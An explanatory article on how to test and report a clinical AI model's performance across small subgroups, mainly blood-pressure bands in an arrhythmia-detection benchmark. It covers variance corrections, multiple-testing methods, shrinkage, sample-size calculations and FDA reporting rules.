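For atrial fibrillation, results differ less between pressure bands than chance would predict, so there is no sign that pressure has a real effect. For the two tachycardias, the variance left after accounting for chance is much less certain than it looks, because three or four bands are too few to estimate a variance well.

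The patient counts are correct only if each patient stays in one band. If patients move between bands, each band contains more patients and the bands share some of their noise, so the remainder would be larger. Counting the roughly 130 segments from four patients as independent cases would reduce the sampling variance to 0.0006, and almost all the variation for supraventricular tachycardia would then look real.

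### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance can be badly wrong. In one simulation, they gave a model a true accuracy of 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. The sampling variance in each group is 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032, and the correction removes it on average.

The bootstrap, however, resamples people whose measured results already contain one round of noise, and the resampling adds a second. The variance between the resampled groups is therefore about 0.0063. Subtracting 0.0032 leaves about 0.003, although the true value is zero. Lum and colleagues propose a second correction that removes both rounds. For a proportion with true value p, measured on n people, the two rounds together have a variance of

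2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n².

They then simulated 1,000 datasets for each of four situations and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| People per group | True accuracy | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 | 0.80 in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
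| 10 to 90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Correcting the intervals also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals showed that the model's sensitivity differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals included zero after both corrections.

The method would work less well in the benchmark's smallest bands. Researchers have to estimate the true proportion, p, from each resample. In a group with few cases, the resampled proportion is often 0 or 1, so the formula estimates the noise as zero. With four positive cases, the formula would on average subtract only 56% of the noise it should. The simulations did not test groups this small, as their smallest groups had 10 people.

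### Testing for a difference

To test whether two AUROCs from separate groups of patients differ, DeLong's method divides their difference by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For supraventricular tachycardia, the AUROCs of the best and worst pressure bands differ by 0.46. If each band has four patients and a standard error of 0.145, the difference is 2.24 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.025. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

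That test is misleading because the two bands were chosen for being the furthest apart. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.30 between the best and worst of four bands. Four bands make six pairs, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by six, which gives 0.15.

A heterogeneity test compares all the bands at once, which avoids having to choose a pair. It divides each band's squared distance from the average by that band's sampling variance, then adds up the results. If the bands are truly equal, the expected total is the number of bands minus one. For supraventricular tachycardia, the total is 6.5 against an expected 3, and the p-value is 0.09.

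A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one, so it doesn't need a formula for the standard error. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tests gaps in sensitivity and false-alarm rate this way. It shuffles labels separately among patients with and without the condition, so each group keeps the same number of positive cases. In the pulse benchmark, researchers would have to keep each patient's segments together when shuffling. When patients appear in several bands, resampling whole patients is safer than DeLong's test for separate samples.

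### Correcting for 97 tests

If the network performed equally well in every band and the researchers tested all 97 pressure and heart-rate results at the 5% level, about five would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005. This requires a difference of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96.

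Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection. It applies the Bonferroni limit to the smallest p-value, divides 5% by one test fewer for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails. The Romano–Wolf method also accounts for correlation between the tests. It resamples the patients, records the largest test statistic across all groups in each resample, and uses these values to set the limit that a test statistic must exceed. When groups share many patients, their results tend to be correlated, so this limit is lower than Bonferroni's.

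All three methods limit the chance of making even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of findings that are false. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with a limit of 5% × k / (number of tests). The largest p-value below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all smaller ones. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this approach to flag groups in which a model performs differently. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests it on 1,000 simulated people in 26 groups. If no group truly differs, every flag is false, so the method limits the chance of raising any flag.

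The choice of correction depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads only to further checks, a few false flags are acceptable. Holm or Romano–Wolf would be more suitable if the hospital plans to turn the software off in a flagged band.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also includes tests that flag a group only when its result falls outside a chosen tolerance. This matters for common rhythms, where even small differences can be statistically significant. With enough patients, an AUROC of 0.95 for atrial fibrillation at low pressure would be significantly lower than 0.99 at normal pressure, but a hospital might not consider the difference important.

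### What a non-significant result means

A test with few patients often misses large differences. If the true AUROC is 0.90 in one band and 0.60 in another, and each band has four positive patients, DeLong's test would miss the difference in roughly six of ten samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70, researchers would need about 120 positive patients in each band for a single test, and about 290 with a Bonferroni correction for 97 tests. The whole benchmark dataset has 53 patients with ventricular tachycardia.

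Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find nothing because there is no gap, because the test looked at the wrong features, or because a group was too small. They simulated 16 diseases and split the patients in 15 ways, such as by income and insurance. For each split, they counted the diseases with a significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Significance therefore depended on the test's ability to detect a gap as well as on the gap's size.

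To show that a model performs similarly in two bands, researchers can choose the largest difference they would accept and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If they would accept a difference of 0.05 in AUROC, an interval of −0.02 to 0.03 supports similar performance, but an interval of −0.30 to 0.25 is too wide to do so. Neither difference is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero.

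### Borrowing information from other bands

Instead of estimating each band separately, researchers can use the other bands to improve a noisy estimate. Shrinkage pulls each result toward the average of similar groups, and pulls harder when the result is noisier. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses

new estimate = average + w × (measured value − average), where w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance).

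For supraventricular tachycardia, the estimated true variance is 0.024 and the sampling variance is 0.021, so w is 0.54.

| Pressure band | Measured AUROC | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Shrinkage reduces the gap between the best and worst band from 0.46 to 0.25, but the estimates remain imprecise. An interval for stage 1 hypertension would still run from about 0.38 to 0.79, even without accounting for uncertainty in the true variance.

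In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested shrinkage on hospital records of patients with diabetes. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then repeatedly drew test samples of 5,000 and estimated performance in 32 groups defined by age, race and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 cases, and one had six.

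Their own method, structured regression, treats each group's measured result as its true performance plus noise. It predicts the true performance from the group's age, race and sex, from clinical features such as previous hospital stays, and from an effect specific to that group. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the method returns the measured results, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. The researchers choose the penalty by cross-validation.

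Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the related James–Stein method all had much smaller errors than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression was usually the best. Its confidence intervals had close to the right coverage but were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. There is no standard way to calculate intervals for the other two methods. Ordinary intervals around shrunken estimates are too narrow because they don't account for the bias that shrinkage introduces.

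Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether performance varied between groups at all. They found no detectable variation in AUROC or in the share of missed cases. They attribute the result for missed cases to small samples and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

Researchers also use shrinkage to estimate how well a treatment works in different patient groups. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), results from pairs of identical late-stage trials suggest that shrinkage can predict better than standard estimates.

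However, shrinkage can hide a band where the model fails. Suppose the average AUROC is 0.90, the true variance between bands is 0.01, and one band with three positive patients has a measured AUROC of 0.50. Its sampling variance is about 0.028, so w is 0.26 and the shrunken estimate is 0.79. If the model really does no better than chance in that band, shrinkage makes a dangerous failure look like a modest drop. The method is most accurate on average over many bands, but a hospital may care most about the worst one. Showing the measured value and the number of patients beside the shrunken estimate reduces this risk.

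The choice of average also matters, because pulling the estimate for ventricular tachycardia toward the average for all rhythms would make it look more like the estimate for sinus rhythm, which the network detects much better. For the pulse benchmark, a structured regression could include an effect for each rhythm, each band and each combination of the two. Estimates for a rare rhythm would then draw mainly on results for the same rhythm in other bands.

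### An audit of 158 intensive-care subgroups

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) trained a random forest and a logistic regression to predict death in the hospital, using 39,046 intensive-care admissions, and compared them on 50,650 others. The study measured the gap in AUROC between the two models within each of 158 subgroups, not the gap between subgroups, but the same statistical problems apply. The subgroups were chosen in advance and defined by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, and by combinations of these.

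In nine subgroups, the gap was distinguishable from a minimum of 0.05. Eight of the nine consisted of heart patients, such as men with a heart diagnosis or heart patients aged 80 or over, so they are largely one finding. Of the nine, only the group of all 3,386 heart patients was large enough for adequate power, meaning a good chance of detecting an important gap. Adu Bonsu could calculate power for 156 subgroups. Power was adequate in 75% of those defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

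The study also ranked subgroups by an index that combines the gap with the death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest value, 0.31, above the 0.25 threshold for high priority. But the interval, 0.22 to 0.40, included the threshold, and no subgroup passed the full test for high priority, with or without a Romano–Wolf correction.

In simulations, results for the smallest groups were unreliable. The 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 10 patients, 93% with 25 and about 95% with 100 or more. With 25 patients and no true gap, the detection procedure still reported one 61% of the time. This may be partly because it uses the absolute size of the gap, which can't be negative, so any noise pushes it above zero.

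The order of the subgroups was also unstable. Their ranking by the index on the test data had a correlation of only 0.03 with their ranking by gap size on separate validation data. The two rankings measure somewhat different things, but Adu Bonsu treats the result as a warning that the order may not hold in new data.

When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, the number of subgroups with a gap above the minimum rose from 9 to 67. Five models make ten pairs, and the analysis used the largest gap among them. Some of the increase therefore comes from the same inflation that affects the gap between the best and worst band.

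### Automated searches for failing subgroups

Some programs search for subgroups that nobody defined in advance. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) describe one called AFISP and apply it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Their analysis used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, such as other illnesses and how the patient was admitted.

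AFISP first finds the part of the data where the model's expected error is highest. It shrinks this part until the AUROC falls below a chosen limit, in this case 0.944, the score of a simpler model. A second algorithm then looks for short rules that describe the patients in this part, each using up to three characteristics. Finally, AFISP tests each rule's subgroup, with a Holm–Bonferroni correction, and discards subgroups with small effects.

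AFISP found 13 failing subgroups. The worst contained 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81 (interval 0.78 to 0.84), compared with 0.986 overall. An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics found 748 failing subgroups, including all 13, but many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In a simulation with one planted failure, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time, but AFISP was much faster when there were many characteristics.

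Some of AFISP's findings are weaker than the reported p-values suggest. For patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the AUROC interval was 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the limit of 0.944. But Subbaswamy and colleagues report corrected p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 subgroups. The p-values could be this small if their test treated 100 bootstrap resamples as 100 separate measurements. The worst subgroups probably do fall below the limit, because their AUROCs are much lower than 0.944.

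Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for failures in a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They used visual features and the model's scores to form 15 groups on 22,263 validation images, then measured performance on 22,281 test images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age and sex. After a Bonferroni correction, 7 groups differed significantly from the remaining images in sensitivity, 10 in specificity and only 1 in AUROC.

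Some of these gaps result from how the groups were formed. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted mostly of images that the model had scored as positive. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, as expected for any group selected for high scores. Its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.86 overall, but selecting images with similar scores also makes them harder to rank. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a specialist, which could be useful whatever the cause of the gap.

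Testing the groups on separate images was still an important safeguard. Suppose a program examines 100 subgroups that all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.05. The lowest measured value will be about 0.67 on average, but the same subgroup will average about 0.80 in new patients. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, warn that their search produces biased estimates when it uses the same data to find subgroups and to measure performance in them. They recommend searching one part of the data and measuring performance in another.

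Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step. Half of the benchmark's test data would contain only five or six patients with ventricular tachycardia, about two of whom would have pressure recordings. A search could suggest a pressure band where the model fails on that rhythm, but researchers would need recordings from new patients to confirm it.

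## Reporting results by physiological state

Researchers who record new patients to check a suspected weak band can decide beforehand how many patients they need and what to report. After the test, no method of analysis can make up for too few positive patients.

### Choices to make before the test

Researchers need to set the limits of each band before seeing the scores, along with a rule for readings that fit two bands, such as 125/55 in the benchmark. A researcher who assigns these readings after seeing the scores could improve either band's result. Sutariya and Petersen similarly warn about choosing subgroups after seeing the results.

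Researchers also need to name one primary measure. In one of Sutariya and Petersen's case studies, the accuracy of a model that detects malignant skin lesions differed significantly between subgroups. Most of these differences varied with how common malignant lesions were in each group, and none of the differences in AUROC was significant. If accuracy had been the primary measure, the researchers would have reported that the model was failing for one group.

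Roy and colleagues choose the performance measure based on how staff use the score. A hospital may use a readmission score to decide who gets follow-up visits. A missed patient loses care, while a false alarm only wastes a visit, so the share of missed cases matters most. For a sepsis alarm, they compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because nurses start to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. Doctors may use a predicted risk of death when they discuss the goals of treatment with families, so the measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed death rates. By the same reasoning, the primary measure for a ventricular tachycardia alarm would be the share of patients or episodes it misses at a fixed number of false alarms per day.

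### How many positive patients a band needs

Suppose a hospital wants a 95% interval of ±0.05 around the AUROC in one band. It expects an AUROC of 0.80 and a prevalence of 1.8%. The standard error then has to be 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, solved Newcombe's standard-error formula for the number of patients, which researchers had previously found by computer search. With A for the AUROC, p for the prevalence and SE for the target standard error, the number of patients N is

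k = A(1 − A) / (SE² × p(1 − p))

d = (1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)

N = (kd + √(k²d² + 16k(1 − d))) / 4.

Here k is about 13,910 and d is 0.611, so the hospital needs 4,252 patients, including about 77 with the condition. If the AUROC were 0.75, the hospital would need 5,125 patients, and if it were 0.85, 3,271.

The simple formula from earlier gives about 110 positive patients for the same precision. It assumes that scores vary more among positive cases than among negative ones, whereas Newcombe's formula treats the two classes alike. Nobody knows before the test which assumption is closer to the truth, so 110 is the safer target.

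Both numbers count patients with one result each. In the pulse-sensor dataset, 53 of 6,189 patients had ventricular tachycardia, and 39% of all patients had pressure recordings. At those rates, getting 77 positive patients in each of five pressure bands would take about 116,000 intensive-care patients, all reserved for testing. That assumes that each patient falls in only one band and that the bands fill evenly, which they wouldn't.

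AUROC is usually not the measure that needs the most patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate how many patients each of four measures needs and take the largest number. The first measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 when the model predicts the right total. The second is the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The third is AUROC, and the fourth is net benefit, which weighs correct detections against false alarms at the threshold doctors would use.

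They apply the method to a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that affects 43% of them.

| Measure | Width of 95% interval wanted | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (expected 0.77) | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

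The study therefore needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of them will have missing data. The older rule of thumb is at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. Riley and colleagues simulated calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model with different numbers of events. With 100 events, the observed risk at a given prediction varied by 0.20 to 0.25 from one simulated study to the next. With 408 events, it varied by 0.05 to 0.15 over most of the range.

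In one of their checks, which assumed that patients' predicted risks were more alike, estimating the calibration slope required more than 949 patients. If the model uses a vital sign, patients within one band of that sign will usually have more similar predicted risks than the full set of patients. A band may therefore need more events than the whole test did.

Estimating the observed/expected ratio precisely also takes many patients when the outcome is rare, because the ratio's standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on ovarian cancer surgery, applies Riley's method to a future model of postoperative death, with an expected death rate of 2%. A confidence interval 0.2 wide for the ratio would require 18,839 patients, of whom about 377 would be expected to die.

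All these formulas require an assumption about the model's true performance. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* treats that performance as uncertain instead of fixing one value. Riley and colleagues suggest simply repeating the calculation with the assumed AUROC 0.05 higher and 0.05 lower.

### The smallest difference a band can show

Precise results in each band don't guarantee that a test can detect a difference between two of them. KAISEN, the auditing tool by Roy and colleagues, calculates the smallest gap in sensitivity that a test would detect 80% of the time:

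smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of positive cases in the smallest group and p is an assumed rate, which they set at 0.30. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The table applies this formula with a sensitivity of 0.80 and adds the equivalent for AUROC. It assumes two bands of equal size, one result per patient and plenty of negative cases.

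| Positive patients per band | AUROC of 0.80, 95% interval | Smallest detectable gap in AUROC | Smallest detectable gap in sensitivity | Observed/expected ratio of 1, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | ±0.62 |
| 20 | ±0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 | ±0.44 |
| 50 | ±0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | ±0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | ±0.20 |
| 200 | ±0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | ±0.14 |

Researchers can read the minimum number of positive patients from such a table once they know how large a difference would change how doctors use the model. If a drop of 0.15 in AUROC would matter, each band needs about 50 positive patients, and more if the researchers compare many bands. Researchers who already have the data can instead start from the number of positive patients and work out how large a difference they could detect. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the expected interval before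 spending money or time on obtaining a dataset.

The minimum for reporting a group's results has to count only positive patients, or only negative patients if there are fewer of them, as Pollet and McDermott's minimum does. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets users set a minimum group size, but that minimum counts everyone in the group, as does the toolbox's threshold for switching interval methods.

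In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the model's error rates differed by 0.11 between age groups, and this gap was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The test could not detect an age gap smaller than 0.33, so the result is only weak evidence about whether age matters. In 12 of the 15 divisions, the observed gap was smaller than the test could detect.

The check is somewhat strict, since seven of those 12 divisions still had a significant gap in all 16 diseases, perhaps because the largest gap was sometimes in false alarms, which depend on negative cases. The check is most useful for identifying groups too small for any test to be informative. When Roy and colleagues divided patients by race and insurance together, the smallest group had three positive cases, and the smallest detectable gap was 1.02, which is more than the maximum possible difference of 1 between two rates.

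### A table that readers can judge

For each band, a reader needs the numbers of positive and negative patients, and of positive and negative segments, in the test data. Counts from the whole dataset can mislead. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Cheng, Ye and Wei, 2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital among intensive-care patients with brain injuries and other severe neurological illness. It reports the deaths for each diagnosis, which few studies do. The smallest group, patients with infections of the central nervous system, had 41 deaths in the hospital database used to build the model. But four-fifths of that database was used for training, so the internal test set probably contained about eight of those deaths. The external database, used only for testing, contained 26 deaths in this group.

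Counts also let readers check the intervals. Cheng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.841 with an interval of ±0.020 from 203 deaths in the internal test, and 0.801 with an interval of about ±0.023 from 686 deaths in the external test. The internal interval should be much wider than the external one because it comes from fewer deaths. The simple formula gives ±0.034 for the internal test and ±0.020 for the external test, so the reported internal interval is probably too narrow.

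The AUROC in each band needs a confidence interval computed by resampling whole patients. It also helps to state how many segments came from the patient who contributed the most, since one patient can dominate the result.

The table should report sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that staff will use. Developers have to choose that cut-off on data other than the test data and apply it to every band. Cheng and colleagues fixed theirs on the development data and left it unchanged for both tests. In the external test, the model flagged 73% of the patients who died, with a specificity of 74%. The positive predictive value was 30%, and they note that this means about 70% of patients flagged as high risk left the hospital alive. They conclude that nobody should limit a patient's treatment based on the score alone.

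Results at a single cut-off can reveal a problem that AUROC does not. When Sutariya and Petersen's chest X-ray model was used to identify scans with no disease, its specificity at one cut-off differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUROC did not.

The results table should have a column for prevalence, because positive predictive value can't be compared between bands without it. One more column can report calibration, as the ratio of observed to expected events with its interval. Many papers instead use the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk after patients are sorted into bins by predicted risk. Sutariya and Petersen point out that this error depends on the number of patients. If a model correctly gives every patient a risk of 10%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 in a band of ten patients and about 0.008 in a band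 of 1,000. The smaller band would look nine times worse calibrated, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

Finally, the row for all data should cover the same patients as the bands beneath it.

### The ventricular tachycardia row, rewritten

The table shows the benchmark's pressure results for ventricular tachycardia in this form. "About" marks values estimated from the sizes of the dataset and test folds, and NR marks values that Moulaeifard and colleagues don't report.

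| | Everyone with pressure recordings | Low | Normal | Elevated | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the rhythm | about 4 | about 1–2 | about 1–2 | NR | NR | about 1–2 |
| Segments with the rhythm | about 100 | about 33 | about 33 | NR | NR | about 33 |
| Patients without it | about 470 | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| AUROC | NR | 0.92 | 0.92 | NR | NR | 0.42 |
| 95% interval, by patient | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
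| Sensitivity at one fixed cut-off | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Specificity at that cut-off | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Observed/expected ratio | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |

The paper gives a sensitivity and specificity for three of these bands, such as 0.90 and 0.86 at low pressure. These values don't belong in this table because the researchers seem to have chosen a new cut-off for each band.

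A reader can still roughly estimate the missing intervals. If each band has two positive patients, the simple formula, with the standard error calculated from each possible true value, gives an interval of about 0.5 to 1.0 for the AUROC of 0.92 and about 0.2 to 0.8 for the AUROC of 0.42.

Other researchers could get the missing counts from the dataset's file. They could also rerun the network to set a common cut-off and check calibration, because Moulaeifard and colleagues have published their code.

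### What to do with a band that has almost no positive patients

Multifocal atrial tachycardia is even rarer in the test data than ventricular tachycardia. Moulaeifard and colleagues report a dash for it in two pressure bands, for lack of samples, and AUROCs of 0.94, 0.84 and 0.87 in the other three, with a sensitivity of 1.00 in two of those three. About three test patients have this rhythm, and probably only one of them has pressure recordings, so all three AUROCs may describe a single person whose pressure moved between bands. Reporting a dash can be sensible, but only if researchers state the rule for using it. A rule based on the number of patients would probably have put dashes in all five bands.

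Printing a dash instead of a result stops readers from quoting a sensitivity of 1.00 that came from one patient. But they also can't tell a band with no positive patients from one with nine, or combine the band with results from elsewhere. If 30 hospitals each had four patients with a rhythm and each published a dash, the evidence from 120 patients would be lost.

Farooq's *stratum-eval*, a framework for evaluating clinical models, marks any cell with fewer than 30 cases as underpowered and withholds its estimate but keeps the row. In its demonstration, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 35 test stays in intensive care. Every cell that combined sex with time period fell below 30, so the software withheld its estimate. The rule covered only those combined cells, though, and the table of results by time period still gives AUROCs of 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 and 0.71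 for rows of eight or nine stays each. Farooq warns readers to interpret these with caution, which would have been unnecessary if the same minimum had applied to every table.

Printing the estimate with its wide interval keeps more of the information and shows the uncertainty. For the 17 men in the same test, Farooq reports an AUROC of 0.83 with an interval of 0.57 to 1.00. However, people repeat the 0.83 and drop the interval. With only two or three positive patients, even the interval is untrustworthy, and a raw result such as "the alarm sounded for two of three patients" is less misleading than any percentage. Another team can also add those counts to its own.

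Cheng and colleagues label their small groups exploratory, which is a useful warning not to rely on those results. They summarize the subgroup results as an AUROC generally above 0.76, without an interval for each group. For the infection group in the external test, an AUROC of 0.76 from 26 deaths would have an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.87. A doctor can't tell from the label whether the model might be nearly useless in that group or almost as good as elsewhere.

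Merging neighboring bands puts more positive patients in each band without requiring new data. Supraventricular tachycardia has perhaps 15 test patients across four pressure bands. Two wider bands would hold seven or eight each, and the standard error of the AUROC would fall from about 0.15 to 0.11. But merging can hide a failure if the model does well in one of the original bands and badly in the other. Researchers who merge after seeing the results can also hide a band with poor results. They can avoid this by writing down beforehand which bands they will merge if counts are too low. Merging would barely help for ventricular tachycardia, because even a single band covering all pressures would contain only about four patients.

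Only data from more hospitals would provide enough patients with the rarest rhythms. Riley and colleagues recommend combining patient records from several studies or health systems when one source is too small. But hospitals differ in their sensors, in how nurses record rhythms and in which patients get an arterial catheter. If researchers compute a single AUROC from all the records, it will partly measure whether the model can tell the hospitals apart. Instead, they can compare each positive patient only with negative patients from the same hospital, calculate the share of those negatives that the model scores lower than the positive patient, and average these shares over all hospitals. A hospital with one positive patient can still contribute. This average could hide a hospital where the model fails.

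The best way to report a small group depends on how many positive patients it has. With 20 or more, a flagged estimate with its interval is informative. With fewer, counts without a percentage are safer and still allow pooling. Either way, researchers need to set the limit first. Roy and colleagues hadn't set a minimum cell size for their combined groups. These groups had the largest gaps in the study, up to 0.70, but the researchers could only describe the gaps, without testing them or making claims about them.

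### Wording that matches the data

Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that their models had "robust performance in external validation and in subgroup analyses" for the common rhythms. The results for atrial fibrillation across blood pressure support this claim best, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 in all five bands, but each band has perhaps 18 positive patients. If each patient counts once, the AUROC is 0.04 lower at low pressure than at normal pressure, with an interval for the difference of about −0.12 to 0.04. It would be more careful to report that the AUROC was high in every pressure band and that a drop of about 0.1 at low pressure remains possible.

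The paper also describes performance as fair and robust across sexes, but notes moderate differences for some rhythms. The AUROC for atrial flutter was 0.84 in women and 0.75 in men, and for ventricular tachycardia it was 0.86 in women and 0.66 in men. The test set had about 11 patients with ventricular tachycardia, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The data therefore can't show whether performance for that rhythm is robust across sexes or worse in men.

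| Result | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval for the difference lies inside a margin fixed beforehand | "Similar at low and normal pressure, to within 0.05" | "Unaffected by blood pressure" |
| The interval includes zero but also a large drop | "Not shown to differ; a drop of 0.12 remains possible" | "Robust across blood pressure" |
| The interval excludes zero after correction for the number of comparisons | "Lower at low pressure in these patients" | "Low pressure degrades the signal" |
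| Fewer positive patients than the preset minimum | "Not assessed: two positive patients" | "No disparity found" |
| The researchers chose the band after seeing the results | "Possible weakness, to test in new patients" | "The model fails in this band" |

Readers can still easily misread "not shown to differ" as "the same", so the sentence needs to say how large a difference the data allow. The third row's wording overstates the evidence about cause, since a different mix of patients could also lower the AUROC.

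Anyone who reports that an audit found nothing also has to state what the audit examined. KAISEN includes a step that attributes a gap to either a misleading input or wrong labels. This step was correct in all 144 controlled cases. When Roy and colleagues ran it on the wrong input columns, it identified none of 48 cases in which an input caused the gap, and its output looked just like that of a working audit.

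### Guidelines and device rules

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for studies of prediction models. Authors who follow it give confidence intervals for performance, including in key subgroups, and justify the size of the study. Riley and colleagues explain that justifying the size means stating the assumed event rate, AUROC and calibration, along with the target widths of the confidence intervals. The public demonstration dataset has just 100 patients, so Farooq marks the sample-size item in his checklist as only partly met, which is more informative than a tick.

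Studies of diagnostic accuracy have their own guideline, STARD, which has a 2025 extension for AI called STARD-AI. Authors who follow STARD state which analyses of variation in accuracy they planned in advance and which were exploratory. Neither guideline sets a minimum number of positive patients per subgroup or treats vital-sign bands as standard subgroups.

Authors can also follow a reporting guideline and still omit information readers need. Cheng and colleagues completed the older 22-item TRIPOD checklist and considered the newer one, yet their article has no interval for any diagnostic group. Riley and colleagues cite reviews showing that many published validation studies are too small to give reliable results even for the whole group. Device makers have reported even less. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined public summaries of 130 FDA-authorized AI devices and found that only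 17 covered performance in demographic subgroups.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, could change that. In it, the agency asks manufacturers for subgroup results and gives examples of a model card, which is a short public description of a model and its performance, and of a public device summary that contains one. The recommendations aren't binding.

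A stricter approach already exists for glucose monitors. In February 2022, FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* set binding requirements for wearable sensors that pass their readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. The regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355, divides readings from adults into glucose ranges and sets an accuracy limit for each. According to the text reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, the share of readings below 70 mg/dL that fall within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value must have a lower one-sided 95% confidence bound above 85%. For the share of readings within 15% of the true value, that bound must exceed 70% between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 80% above 180 mg/dL.

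Because the limit applies to the lower bound, a manufacturer can't pass by testing few patients in a difficult range. If 90 of 100 low readings are accurate, Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 84% and the sensor fails. If 180 of 200 are accurate, the share is still 90%, but the lower bound is 86% and the sensor passes. These calculations treat the readings as independent, but a sensor takes many from each person, so a realistic study needs more readings. The regulation also requires the study to cover the device's whole measuring range.

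Farooq's demonstration, which sets the largest acceptable share of missed sepsis cases at 15%, shows how this differs from an ordinary pass mark. The model missed three of seven cases in men and one of seven in women, so the software reports a violation only for men. But the Wilson interval for women runs from 3% to 51%. Under a rule like the one for glucose monitors, the model would fail for both sexes, because seven cases are too few to show that it misses no more than 15%.

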